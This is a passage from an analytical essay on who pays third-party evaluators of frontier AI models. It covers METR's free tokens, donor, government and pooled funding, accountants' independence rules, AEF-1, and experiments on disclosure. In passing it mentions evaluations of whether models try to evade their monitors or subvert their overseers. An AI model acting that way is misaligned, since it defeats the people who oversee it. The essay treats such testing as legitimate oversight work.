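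That sum is large for an investigation of this size. The report came out four weeks after the first visit. If each of the three investigators had earned a million dollars a year and worked on nothing else in those four weeks, their pay would have come to about $230,000, which is less than OpenAI's contribution in kind was worth.

There are decent reasons not to call a developer's gift of tokens payment. A company under investigation can fairly bear the cost of opening its records. The gift also creates a different incentive from a fee, because an investigator uses more tokens by looking harder.

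These reasons apply only to tokens used in the assessment itself. METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several labs provided ongoing free access even when METR wasn't conducting a specific evaluation. These tokens save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, much as a grant would. Barnes listed the free access among METR's "conflicting incentives", which seems right.

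A theft gives some idea of the amounts involved. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to one developer's public models and run up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks, all on credits the developer had given METR for free. METR failed to notice partly because it was used to large volumes, and partly because there was "no natural token spend ceiling" on tokens it didn't pay for. An organisation with modest needs would probably have noticed sooner, though the thieves' usage doesn't measure METR's own.

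Tokens that a developer supplies for examining its own models are closer to access than to pay, while tokens for other work are payment in kind. The objective-risk test doesn't depend on which label applies. If a developer supplies something worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and can stop supplying it, the recipient has a secondary interest in staying on good terms with the developer. METR's policy removes the fee and much of the conflict, but some remains.

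METR could further reduce its dependence on the companies, for example by buying the tokens with donors' money. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $600,000 "compute budget" that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave the research group in July 2026. Thieves who stole from METR used that much compute in three weeks, so replacing all the companies' tokens might cost METR a lot more. Publishing the yearly value of the tokens from each company would be cheaper and would let readers judge the dependence.

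Another way is to make free access a legal duty. Fortune (2026) reported that under the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are to give external evaluators free access for testing. A developer that has to give evaluators access has less scope to use it as a reward. But the duty covers only testing, so tokens for an evaluator's other research would still be a gift.

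Neither measure would have dealt with another interest that METR disclosed in the Hugging Face report. The investigators knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this, along with METR's need for good working relationships with companies, affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Part of this is a conflict of obligation, since the public benefits both from a blunt report now and from more investigations later. METR's own need for good relationships is an ordinary secondary interest, even though no fee was involved.

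### Does anyone else have the money?

The most common practical objection to refusing developers' money is that only developers can afford this work. Koivula and Tlaie favour independent funding, but they came close to conceding this point in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (July 2025), where they called philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for an ecosystem that could grow.

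A year later, the objection looks weaker. According to METR's *Updates* page, the organisation raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before 14 August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments, tests of companies' monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October.

The $71 million committed to METR in six months doesn't mean it will get $142 million a year, because commitments are promises and donors may spread them over several years. Putting a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, at each of five developers would take 30 people. If each person cost $1 million a year including overheads, the total would be $30 million a year, and the commitments would cover more than two years of that if METR spent them on nothing else. Alternatively, they would cover the tokens for 177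 investigations at the Hugging Face rate, so METR could afford to pay for the tokens in its next one.

Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest an average of at least $200 million a year, and donors have given nothing on that scale. METR is also unusually well known for an evaluator, and a newcomer with a good test for a risk that gets little attention could not count on similar donations. Money from outside the industry is therefore enough to fund a few small expert teams at the leading developers, but probably not yet a large workforce that checks every developer continuously.

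### Donors

Philanthropy came first because it needs no new law or institution. METR's donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. With this many donors, no single one can easily dictate a finding, although the ICML study of system cards suggests the field as a whole draws on a small set of funders.

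Donor funding also creates secondary interests, because an evaluator that relies on grants wants them renewed, just as one paid by a developer wants another contract. People who fund research on catastrophic AI risks generally believe those risks are serious, so an evaluator that depends on them may do better if it finds something alarming, whereas a developer's fee encourages reassuring findings. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk.

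METR's defenders could reply that its trial of programmers made AI look less useful than people thought, which is not a result an alarmist would want. That is a fair answer to a charge of bias, but an evaluator with a good record can still have a conflict of interest, whether its money comes from donors or developers.

Some donors also have stakes in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence. Bak-Coleman compares this to oil companies. Few people would call a group that inspected BP and Shell independent if its money came from a charity funded by the two companies' investors. The comparison is too harsh for METR, which has many donors, but a smaller evaluator with only one or two backers would find it hard to rebut.

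Philanthropy would be a dependable source of funding only if donors committed for several years without conditions, and if more of them came from outside the group of people already worried about AI. Neither change requires anyone's permission, but donors cannot make developers give evaluators access.

### Governments

Governments can do that if legislators give them the power, and they can pay in more than one way. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four routes for developing evaluations: a government agency does the work, the agency works with contractors, third parties do it with grants, or AI companies develop the tests themselves. Only the company route relies on the developers, and the paper lists conflicts of interest among that route's main problems.

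Versions of the other funding routes already exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have not seen. Britain's AI Security Institute is among METR's supporters, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks.

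*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a more ambitious plan to set up a permanent American laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which works for the government but can hire more freely than a department can. The laboratory would have no commercial interests, and it would recruit from the same pool as industry, which would answer the usual complaint that civil service pay cannot attract people who understand frontier models.

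The proposal's title also shows the new secondary interest. A laboratory that exists to support an administration's agenda has a reason to produce results the administration likes. Its tasks would include measuring models and developing benchmarks that help US companies keep their position. An honest evaluation that made a leading American model look dangerous would serve the first task but work against the second.

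Government funding does not guarantee openness either. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on a lawsuit against US agencies and on criticism that they had revealed very little about how they test frontier models. The allegation that this secrecy hides corruption is unproven. But if the public can't see the tests, it has to trust a government evaluator about as blindly as one paid by the developer.

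Legislators would have to fund the evaluators, give them a legal right of access, and protect them from ministers or presidents who dislike a result. This protection has become harder to provide in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists argues in its second proposal, discussed below, that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will erode the ability of independent agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. Other countries don't have that particular problem. Stan notes that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

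### A pooled fund

Developers have most of the money, so some reformers would still use it to fund evaluations but give no developer control over where its money goes. Koivula and Tlaie call their version the AI Assessment Fund.

The money would come mainly from the top AI companies, perhaps as 0.05 percent of each one's capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time of the proposal, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Five contributors would raise between $50 million and $250 million a year, and the total would rise automatically with their capital spending. But capital spending is an odd measure of how much evaluation a developer needs. A company that rents its computing power usually books the rent as an operating cost,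 so it might pay very little while training some of the most capable models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the first members and provide the initial money, possibly by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Having a nonprofit run it should also ease the antitrust worries that arise when competitors share an institution. There is a precedent for this arrangement, since the Meridian Institute initially ran the AI Safety Fund.

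The fund would next decide who counts as an independent assessor. Candidates would need strong internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They would use approved evaluation methods, which could change with the technology. Later, recognised accreditation bodies would take over approving assessors, using formal standards.

Finally, the fund would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate to a different company after a set period and could report attempts at interference through a protected channel. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

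How much a pooled fund helps depends on whether its contributors want different things. The hypothetical evaluator expected to lose $600,000 by writing a harsh report, because the report would cut its chance of renewing a $3 million contract by 20 percentage points. Suppose a fund with five members now makes the decision, and the offended developer can lower the evaluator's chances by only 4 points. The expected loss falls to $120,000. But if the other four members also prefer gentle evaluators, all five may press the fund to choose one, and the expected loss would rise back towards $600,000.

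Under a pooled fund, the evaluator's secondary interest becomes the industry's collective goodwill. A pool gives much more protection to an evaluator who criticises one company than to one whose methods would cause trouble for all of them. If contributions are voluntary, the fund's administrator has the same problem, since losing one of five equal members would cut its income by a fifth. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies with credible assessments, and that liability law could make developers want such assessments. Both ideas would give companies a reason to stay in the pool, but Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are hard to insure because losses may occur everywhere at once.

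Setting the fund up would need no legislation, only an agreement among fierce competitors to pay for inspectors they couldn't choose.

### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body instead of the fund. The memo objects that AI safety claims rest on evaluations by the developers themselves or by vendors they select, whereas manufacturers of cars, toys, aircraft and drugs don't simply certify their own products.

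Under the proposal, developers that opt in would pay fees to finance the system, including the auditors' work. This funding is meant to be steady enough for new auditing firms to enter the market. Auditors would apply for accreditation and have to meet minimum benchmarks and standards, and the government would oversee the auditing firms directly. When a model needed an audit, the clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign an accredited auditor.

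The memo also compares the plan to the auditing of company accounts, which accredited outsiders carry out under an independent board with government oversight. The plan goes further than this comparison suggests, because companies still choose their own financial auditors. The clearinghouse would take away developers' choice of evaluator, which addresses the problem of the ten honest evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a milder measure, a broker that helps evaluators and companies find each other, but a developer could still turn down any evaluator it finds too strict.

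The opt-in fee is the weak point because a developer that expects a bad audit has the most reason to stay out, and one that has just received one has a reason to leave. Congress could make participation a condition of selling to the government, or make the fee compulsory. A compulsory fee would prevent developers from leaving the clearinghouse but would probably meet much stronger opposition in Congress.

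The clearinghouse would have a secondary interest in keeping its fee payers, and as a federal body it would also face pressure from whoever controls its budget and appointments. The memo acknowledges the political danger and proposes that private auditors make the technical judgments while the government oversees the auditors. That puts some distance between politicians and the findings, but an official who can withdraw an auditor's accreditation can still intimidate the auditor.

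Accreditation is also difficult because there is little agreement on what a good evaluation is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If the clearinghouse set its benchmarks too early, auditors could pass a company using tests that everyone knew were inadequate. The center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

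Neutral assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. The Indian state of Gujarat had enough pollution auditors for an experiment to assign them at random. But only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model's attempts to evade its monitors, so a clearinghouse might have only two to choose between.

### Who would still control what

The table compares the alternatives on the powers that a paying developer holds and on which way the new payer's interests are likely to bias the evaluation.

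| Payer | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can stop the money | Likely pressure on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, directly | The developer | The developer | Towards reassurance |
| Donors | The developer, by invitation | The donors | Often towards alarm; towards reassurance if donors hold AI investments |
| Government | The government, if it has a right of access | Legislators or ministers | Towards whatever suits current policy |
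| Pooled industry fund | The fund | The developers, jointly or by leaving | Towards methods the whole industry can tolerate |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt out, or Congress | A mixture of industry and political pressure |

Donations are the only alternative to developers' fees that already funds evaluators working inside the leading developers. Developers still choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that refuses fees today still needs the developer's invitation.

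In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Certification would give the public an official opinion on which organisations are competent and independent enough to test a frontier model. Whether it also reduces developers' influence over evaluators depends on whether the state lets a certified organisation earn most of its income from one developer that chose it.

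## The case for accepting the money under disclosed safeguards

International rules let company auditors take fees from the clients they audit, though a firm could not draw most of its income from one client for long. Defenders of paid AI evaluation start from this precedent. They agree that a developer's fee creates a conflict of interest under the objective-risk test, but they don't think the evaluator must therefore refuse it, because professions regularly find conflicts and usually manage them.

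Universities allow some conflicts of interest under disclosed safeguards. Under Dartmouth's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a conflict exists if someone's outside interests might reasonably lead an independent observer to question that person's decisions, but some conflicts are permissible. MIT (2025) requires researchers to eliminate some conflicts, but if they disclose fully and promptly, it can often help them manage the rest so that the research continues.

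The most direct statement of this view in AI is Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo Research wants evaluation to follow the example of larger, well-established industries and argues that evaluators should receive fair pay. It generally asks its clients to pay the market value of the work, at least until the field develops a better arrangement. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A business with paying clients can grow without first persuading donors, which matters when it competes with AI companies for staff.

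Defenders can also argue that refusing the fee doesn't free an evaluator from conflicts. METR takes no fees, but it still needs developers' invitations, uses their tokens, and depends on donors for nearly everything else. Unlike the value an evaluator places on being on good terms with a company, a fee is a definite amount that the evaluator can publish, a contract can fix in advance, and a regulator can cap. The strength of this argument depends on the safeguards, and accountants have the most experience with those.

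### How accountants deal with a threat

The international accountants' code, written by IESBA, sets out a procedure that starts with the accountant looking for five kinds of threat. Two of them, self-interest and familiarity, would come up in almost any paid AI evaluation. The others are self-review, where accountants check their own earlier work; advocacy, where they promote the client's position; and intimidation, where actual or perceived pressure deters them from acting objectively.

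The hypothetical evaluator faces a self-interest threat because it gets $3 million of its $5 million income from one developer. It also faces an intimidation threat if, during an argument over a draft, the developer mentions that it has been talking to another evaluator about next year's work. If the evaluator helped design the safeguards it is now testing, it also faces a self-review threat, which would exist even if it had worked for free.

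The accountant then weighs the threats by asking what a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude. Existing conditions, such as an outside regulator or a channel for complaints, can make a threat less serious, but the code reserves the word "safeguards" for actions the accountant takes that effectively reduce the threat to an acceptable level. By this definition, an evaluator's published commitment to integrity isn't a safeguard, and disclosure is one only if it lowers the risk.

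If the threat is still too high, the accountant has to act on it. The hypothetical evaluator could take on other clients until the developer's share of its income fell, or have an outside expert review the report before the developer saw it. If neither was enough, it would have to decline the work. It would also have to repeat the steps whenever the facts changed, for example if the developer offered it a second contract.

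The code sets numerical thresholds for some threats. If a listed company or another client of public importance provides more than 15 percent of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

The invented evaluator's 60 percent is four times that limit. To bring the developer's $3 million down to 15 percent, it would need a total income of $20 million, which means raising another $15 million a year elsewhere. An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from six developers would still exceed the limit, with nearly 17 percent of its income coming from each. It would need seven, the same number of frontier developers that Transluce lists as examples in its independence policy. There are probably too few frontier developers for an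 evaluator funded only by fees to meet the auditors' limit. Realistically, evaluators would have to combine fees with grants or government contracts, or the rule would have to set a higher limit and require more outside review in return.

The code also bans some arrangements outright. An audit firm may not charge a contingent fee for an audit, whatever safeguards it adopts.

### What stands behind American auditors

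Auditors in the United States apply this kind of judgment subject to federal requirements. These include the SEC's independence rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals.

The SEC bans auditors from taking contingent fees from the companies they audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars them from selling those companies certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. The company's audit committee must approve any other services that remain legal.

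The audit committee is probably the most important of these protections. In a listed company it consists of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their board pay, and they hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The company still pays for the audit, but the executives who prepared the accounts do not choose who checks them.

The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step aside after five years, although the firm can keep the client for decades. A firm loses its independence if a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year. Each year, companies publish what they pay their auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It publishes part of what it finds,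 and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on public companies.

AI evaluation has few of these protections, and those it has are mostly voluntary.

| Safeguard | Audits of US public companies | Evaluations of frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No contingent fees | The SEC bans them | OpenAI, Apollo Research and some other evaluators rule them out voluntarily |
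| Limits on other business | The law bans many services, and the audit committee must approve the rest | No common rule |
| Independent hiring | Independent directors hire the auditor | The developer chooses, with no public sign that independent directors decide |
| Rotation | The lead partner leaves after five years | No common rule |
| Waiting period before senior jobs at the client | One year | No common rule |
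| Disclosure of fees | The company publishes the amount every year | Some evaluators disclose that a developer paid; the amounts are mostly private |
| Inspection | The PCAOB inspects firms and can punish them | No equivalent body |

The auditors' example therefore supports accepting the fee when it comes with a set of legal safeguards, most of which are missing in AI. The lack of safeguards on hiring matters most, because a developer paying a fixed fee can still choose a lenient evaluator.

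The work also differs, because auditors check accounts against detailed accounting standards, while AI evaluators often design the test as well as run it. This gives evaluators more discretion, which makes a conflict more severe under Thompson's factors. A fee that is tolerable in an audit could therefore be less tolerable in an evaluation, even with all the auditors' safeguards in place.

Evaluators that refuse fees can also fail the rules that bind accountants, which are stricter about close personal relationships than about fees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic under those rules, because its staff have social ties to people at AI companies.

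### Medicine's stricter default

The 2009 Institute of Medicine report that supplied the definition of a conflict of interest, *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, also recommended a rule for research on human participants that is stricter than the accountants' approach. Under this rule, people generally should not conduct such research if they have a significant financial interest in a product or company that the outcome could affect. An institution could make an exception only if its conflict of interest committee found the person's participation essential and set up an effective way to manage the conflict. The institution would also have to make the exception public.

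A defender of paid evaluation could reply that this presumption is aimed at researchers' personal stakes, such as shares and consulting income. Drug companies routinely pay for trials of their own drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for disclosure when a trial's sponsor pays an investigator more than $25,000, but it doesn't count the cost of conducting the study. An evaluator's fee looks more like a trial budget than a personal stake.

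That reply is sound but incomplete. A trial's sponsor doesn't make the final decision on its drug, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews the plans and the data before the drug can go on sale. Nobody has a comparable role for most AI models. In a small evaluator, the fee for the work also largely becomes the staff's personal income.

If developers applied the committee's presumption to paid evaluators, the exception for essential people would cover some of them. Few teams can investigate whether a model subverts its overseers, so a developer could plausibly argue that it needs a particular one. The argument would fail for a standard test set that a dozen organisations could run, and the exception would cover fewer evaluators as more teams learned to do the difficult work. Since exceptions must be public, the developer would have to explain why no evaluator without a financial tie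 would do. Developers don't currently have to explain this to anyone.

### The rules that evaluators have written

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The main text is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The forum is a network of third-party evaluators with twelve member organisations. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

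AEF-1 combines conditions with a checklist. Section 2.2 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This doesn't forbid a fee, and it sets no percentage of income above which a fee counts as control. The hypothetical evaluator could say that the developer owns no part of it and gives it no orders. A critic could answer that whoever supplies 60 percent of an organisation's income has some control over it, even if they never use it.

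Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts clearly, and the checklist includes questions such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

SecureBio, which co-developed the AEF-1 standard, words its rule on contingent payment more strictly than OpenAI, which promises that payment never depends on results. SecureBio lists, among the ways it fulfils AEF-1, that it never enters a collaboration in which any funding is contingent on the results of its work. That would also rule out a grant for an unrelated project if the grant depended on a good result.

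SecureBio's principles show how an evaluator can follow AEF-1 and still take developers' money. SecureBio asks for funding to cover the cost of the assessment in some engagements with for-profit firms and accepts none in others, and it discloses in every public report whether it received funding. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. It is not yet public whether Anthropic pays SecureBio, but under this policy the first public report on that work should disclose it.

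An evaluator that charges market value, as Apollo Research does, loses a profit when a developer leaves, while one that charges only its costs loses income but no longer has to do the work. The difference is smaller than it looks, because most of the cost is the salaries of the people who write the report. Apollo Research partly makes up for its higher prices by accepting no grants or investments, outside the contracts themselves, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

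Transluce has the most informative disclosure rule. Every year it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025 it received nothing from the companies themselves, but donations from employees' personal holdings made up 38 percent of its revenue. Anthropic employees accounted for 32 percentage points of that and OpenAI employees for 6. A statement that Transluce took no money from developers would have been accurate but misleading. If Transluce ever sells an evaluation, it will also require the developer to disclose the payment, including when the developer uses the results to satisfy a regulator.

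METR's policy covers the conflicts that remain after it has refused fees. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that it couldn't mitigate. Its question about a reasonable outsider's trust works well for conflicts that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but insiders answer it. People who know a colleague well may struggle to imagine how that colleague's job talks with a developer look to a stranger. METR could ask actual outsiders, perhaps by showing a panel a sample of its decisions once a year.

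In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter that goes beyond most of the companies' policies. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out five conditions. The first is independence, which requires evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or offer them payment or any other reward contingent on their findings.

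The ban on other business resembles the ban on auditors selling non-audit services to their audit clients, and it is the condition most likely to exclude an evaluator. Accenture has other dealings with Anthropic, so it could qualify as the company's evaluator only if "significant" were read very narrowly. A specialist like Apollo Research could meet the condition more easily, even though the evaluation fee might be a far larger share of its income. A rule based on financial dependence would probably favor Accenture instead.

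As another condition, the letter calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they will keep their funding after unflattering findings. This goes further than a non-contingent fee, which does not secure next year's contract. None of the paid arrangements now public is known to include such a mechanism. A developer could provide one cheaply by signing a multi-year contract, or by paying a cancellation fee large enough to keep the evaluator running while it found other work.

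The remaining conditions make it easier for others to notice a biased evaluation. Companies should embed several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, with only a time-limited redaction process to protect things like intellectual property and public safety. They should also have as much access as highly privileged employees.

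Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who run or work for evaluators, all signing in a personal capacity. The people from evaluators have a secondary interest of their own, because they stand to gain if companies embed more evaluators. However, they are also asking for conditions that would restrict their organisations' business.

### Gaps in AEF-1

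The most detailed criticism of these rules is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026). Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and cites 39 sources, nearly all about AI, without drawing on the large literature about conflicts of interest in other fields. Medical journal editors manage with a policy about a page long.

The first gap is that the checklist's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator can truthfully answer no after leaving the developer last month, after just finishing consulting work for it, or while considering a job offer from it. Scientific journals normally also ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

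The second gap is in the clause on control, which covers the developer being assessed but not its rivals. A rival could therefore control the evaluator without breaching the clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake the rival held. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing clinical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

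Bak-Coleman also faults AEF-1 for how it treats family and friends, for not addressing donors' stakes in AI companies, and for being unable to deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. In an invented case that combines most of these problems, a man founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he evaluates the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch any of this.

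The word "specific" matters because section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which the man in the story would plainly breach by keeping quiet. Bak-Coleman's own evidence suggests that the general duty can work. One member of a METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", but METR itself disclosed the discussions in the same report.

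That is only a partial defence of AEF-1. A careful evaluator will disclose a job offer whether or not the form asks about it, but a careless or dishonest one will answer only the questions asked, and readers will see reassuring answers with no sign of what is missing. Thompson wanted rules to specify the relevant circumstances in advance partly so that nobody would have to rely on the conflicted person's sense of what matters.

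People involved with the forum had replied to Bak-Coleman's first article on their independence by pointing to AEF-1, and that reply prompted the second article. The employment and competitor gaps would be easy to close. The forum could add a period of years to the question about jobs, ask about pending offers, and extend the control clause to direct competitors. The future access gap is harder to close, because every evaluator hopes for another invitation and disclosing that hope doesn't weaken it.

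### Does disclosure make advice better?

Nearly all these policies rely on disclosure, so it matters how disclosure affects the people who make it and the people who read it. The best-known experiment on these effects had discouraging results.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in a series of jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser, another participant who could examine the jar closely. In one of three versions, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and estimators learned about this incentive in only one of them.

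| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher suggestions, and disclosing the conflict raised those suggestions by a further $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, guessing an average of $6.02 below the suggestion instead of $3.35. This extra $2.67 discount didn't offset the added exaggeration, and disclosure left estimators with less money and advisers with more.

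Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may feel that a warning has given them moral permission to exaggerate. They may also exaggerate deliberately because they expect the other person to discount what they say.

The experiment resembles AI evaluation in that estimators had to rely on someone with a much better view of the jar. Readers of a report on an unreleased model are worse off, since they never see the model. But the advisers were students in a single session with no professional reputation to lose. An evaluator signs its reports, expects to publish more of them, and may see another evaluator test the same model. It also seems unlikely that professionals would change a measured score because they had disclosed a fee, though the same temptation could affect how they word a summary.

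Later experiments found that disclosure works better under some conditions than others. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) let people who received advice punish their advisers at some cost to themselves, and found that disclosure combined with sanctions reduced the advisers' bias. For AI evaluators, this supports pairing disclosure with an inspector that can withdraw accreditation.

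Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Most readers of an evaluation decide in private, so this pressure is more likely to affect an official who has to meet the evaluator in person.

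The most encouraging result for defenders of disclosure is that it can lead people to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. More of them chose not to when they knew they would have to disclose it, so that they could report having none. AI evaluators often have this choice, unlike the coin-jar advisers. A rule that forced every evaluator to publish its exact fees might therefore work mainly by leading some of them to charge less or refuse the money, even though the policy is meant to make accepting it safe.

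The experiments give little support for disclosure on its own. Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it, such as a regulator that can reject the report or a conflict committee that can remove someone from the team.

### Safeguards that someone else enforces

The fullest proposal for that kind of system is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), whose contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper proposes that private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period.

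These measures address several of the gaps between AI evaluation and financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a version of the PCAOB for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public analysis of how good the audits are. If AI companies paid for most of that analysis, it would have the same conflict of interest as the audits.

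The proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on information the company supplies, so a paid auditor at the lowest level depends on the developer for both income and information. Even an honest, unbiased auditor could repeat the developer's mistakes. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

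The main advocates of accepting developers' money treat it as a stopgap. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models that would reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. Apollo Research defends market fees only until other mechanisms become workable, and Anthropic, which pays its evaluator directly, has said that pooled or government funding would be better. These advocates disagree with METR largely over what evaluators should do before a better system exists.

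At present, developers decide which evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic, for example, has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but it chose its evaluators using criteria it wrote itself.

The European AI Office is working on an outside check on evaluators. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be when they assess systemic risks under the EU's code of practice. Experts from 19 organisations attended on 15 July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office proposed a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial,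 financial or operational influence.

A score for financial independence allows for degrees, so an evaluator that receives a small fixed fee from one of many clients could rank well above one that depends on a single contract. A literal reading of "freedom from financial influence" would exclude anyone who takes a developer's fee. Participants asked for clarification on how the office would score financial and management independence, where most disputes over paid evaluation would arise. The office selected them partly for their experience in evaluating these models, so some probably work for organisations it may later score.

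The AI Office gave its current views in October and said they may change as the field develops. If it adds the two scores together, a team's expertise could make up for heavy dependence on one developer, much as the medical committee's exception lets in a conflicted researcher who is essential. If it instead sets a minimum for each score, expertise could not make up for a failing score on independence.

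## The case for judging the work and not its funding

Someone who thinks only the quality of an evaluation matters would see little point in scoring the evaluator's financial independence. They would not let a conflict test decide who may assess a model or how far to believe the result. The fullest defence of this view comes from medicine, where doctors and journal editors have argued about conflict rules for more than thirty years.

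Kenneth Rothman, who edited the journal *Epidemiology*, attacked medical journals' conflict-of-interest policies in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science* (1993). The title refers to the hunt for communists in 1950s America, when people lost their jobs because of whom they knew. *Tainted Science?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports his view that the science counts, not who did it or funded it.

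The cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum revived the argument in three essays for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, including *Understanding Bias* (2015). Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, three former senior editors of that journal, called the essays "seriously flawed and inflammatory" in their *BMJ* reply, *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015).

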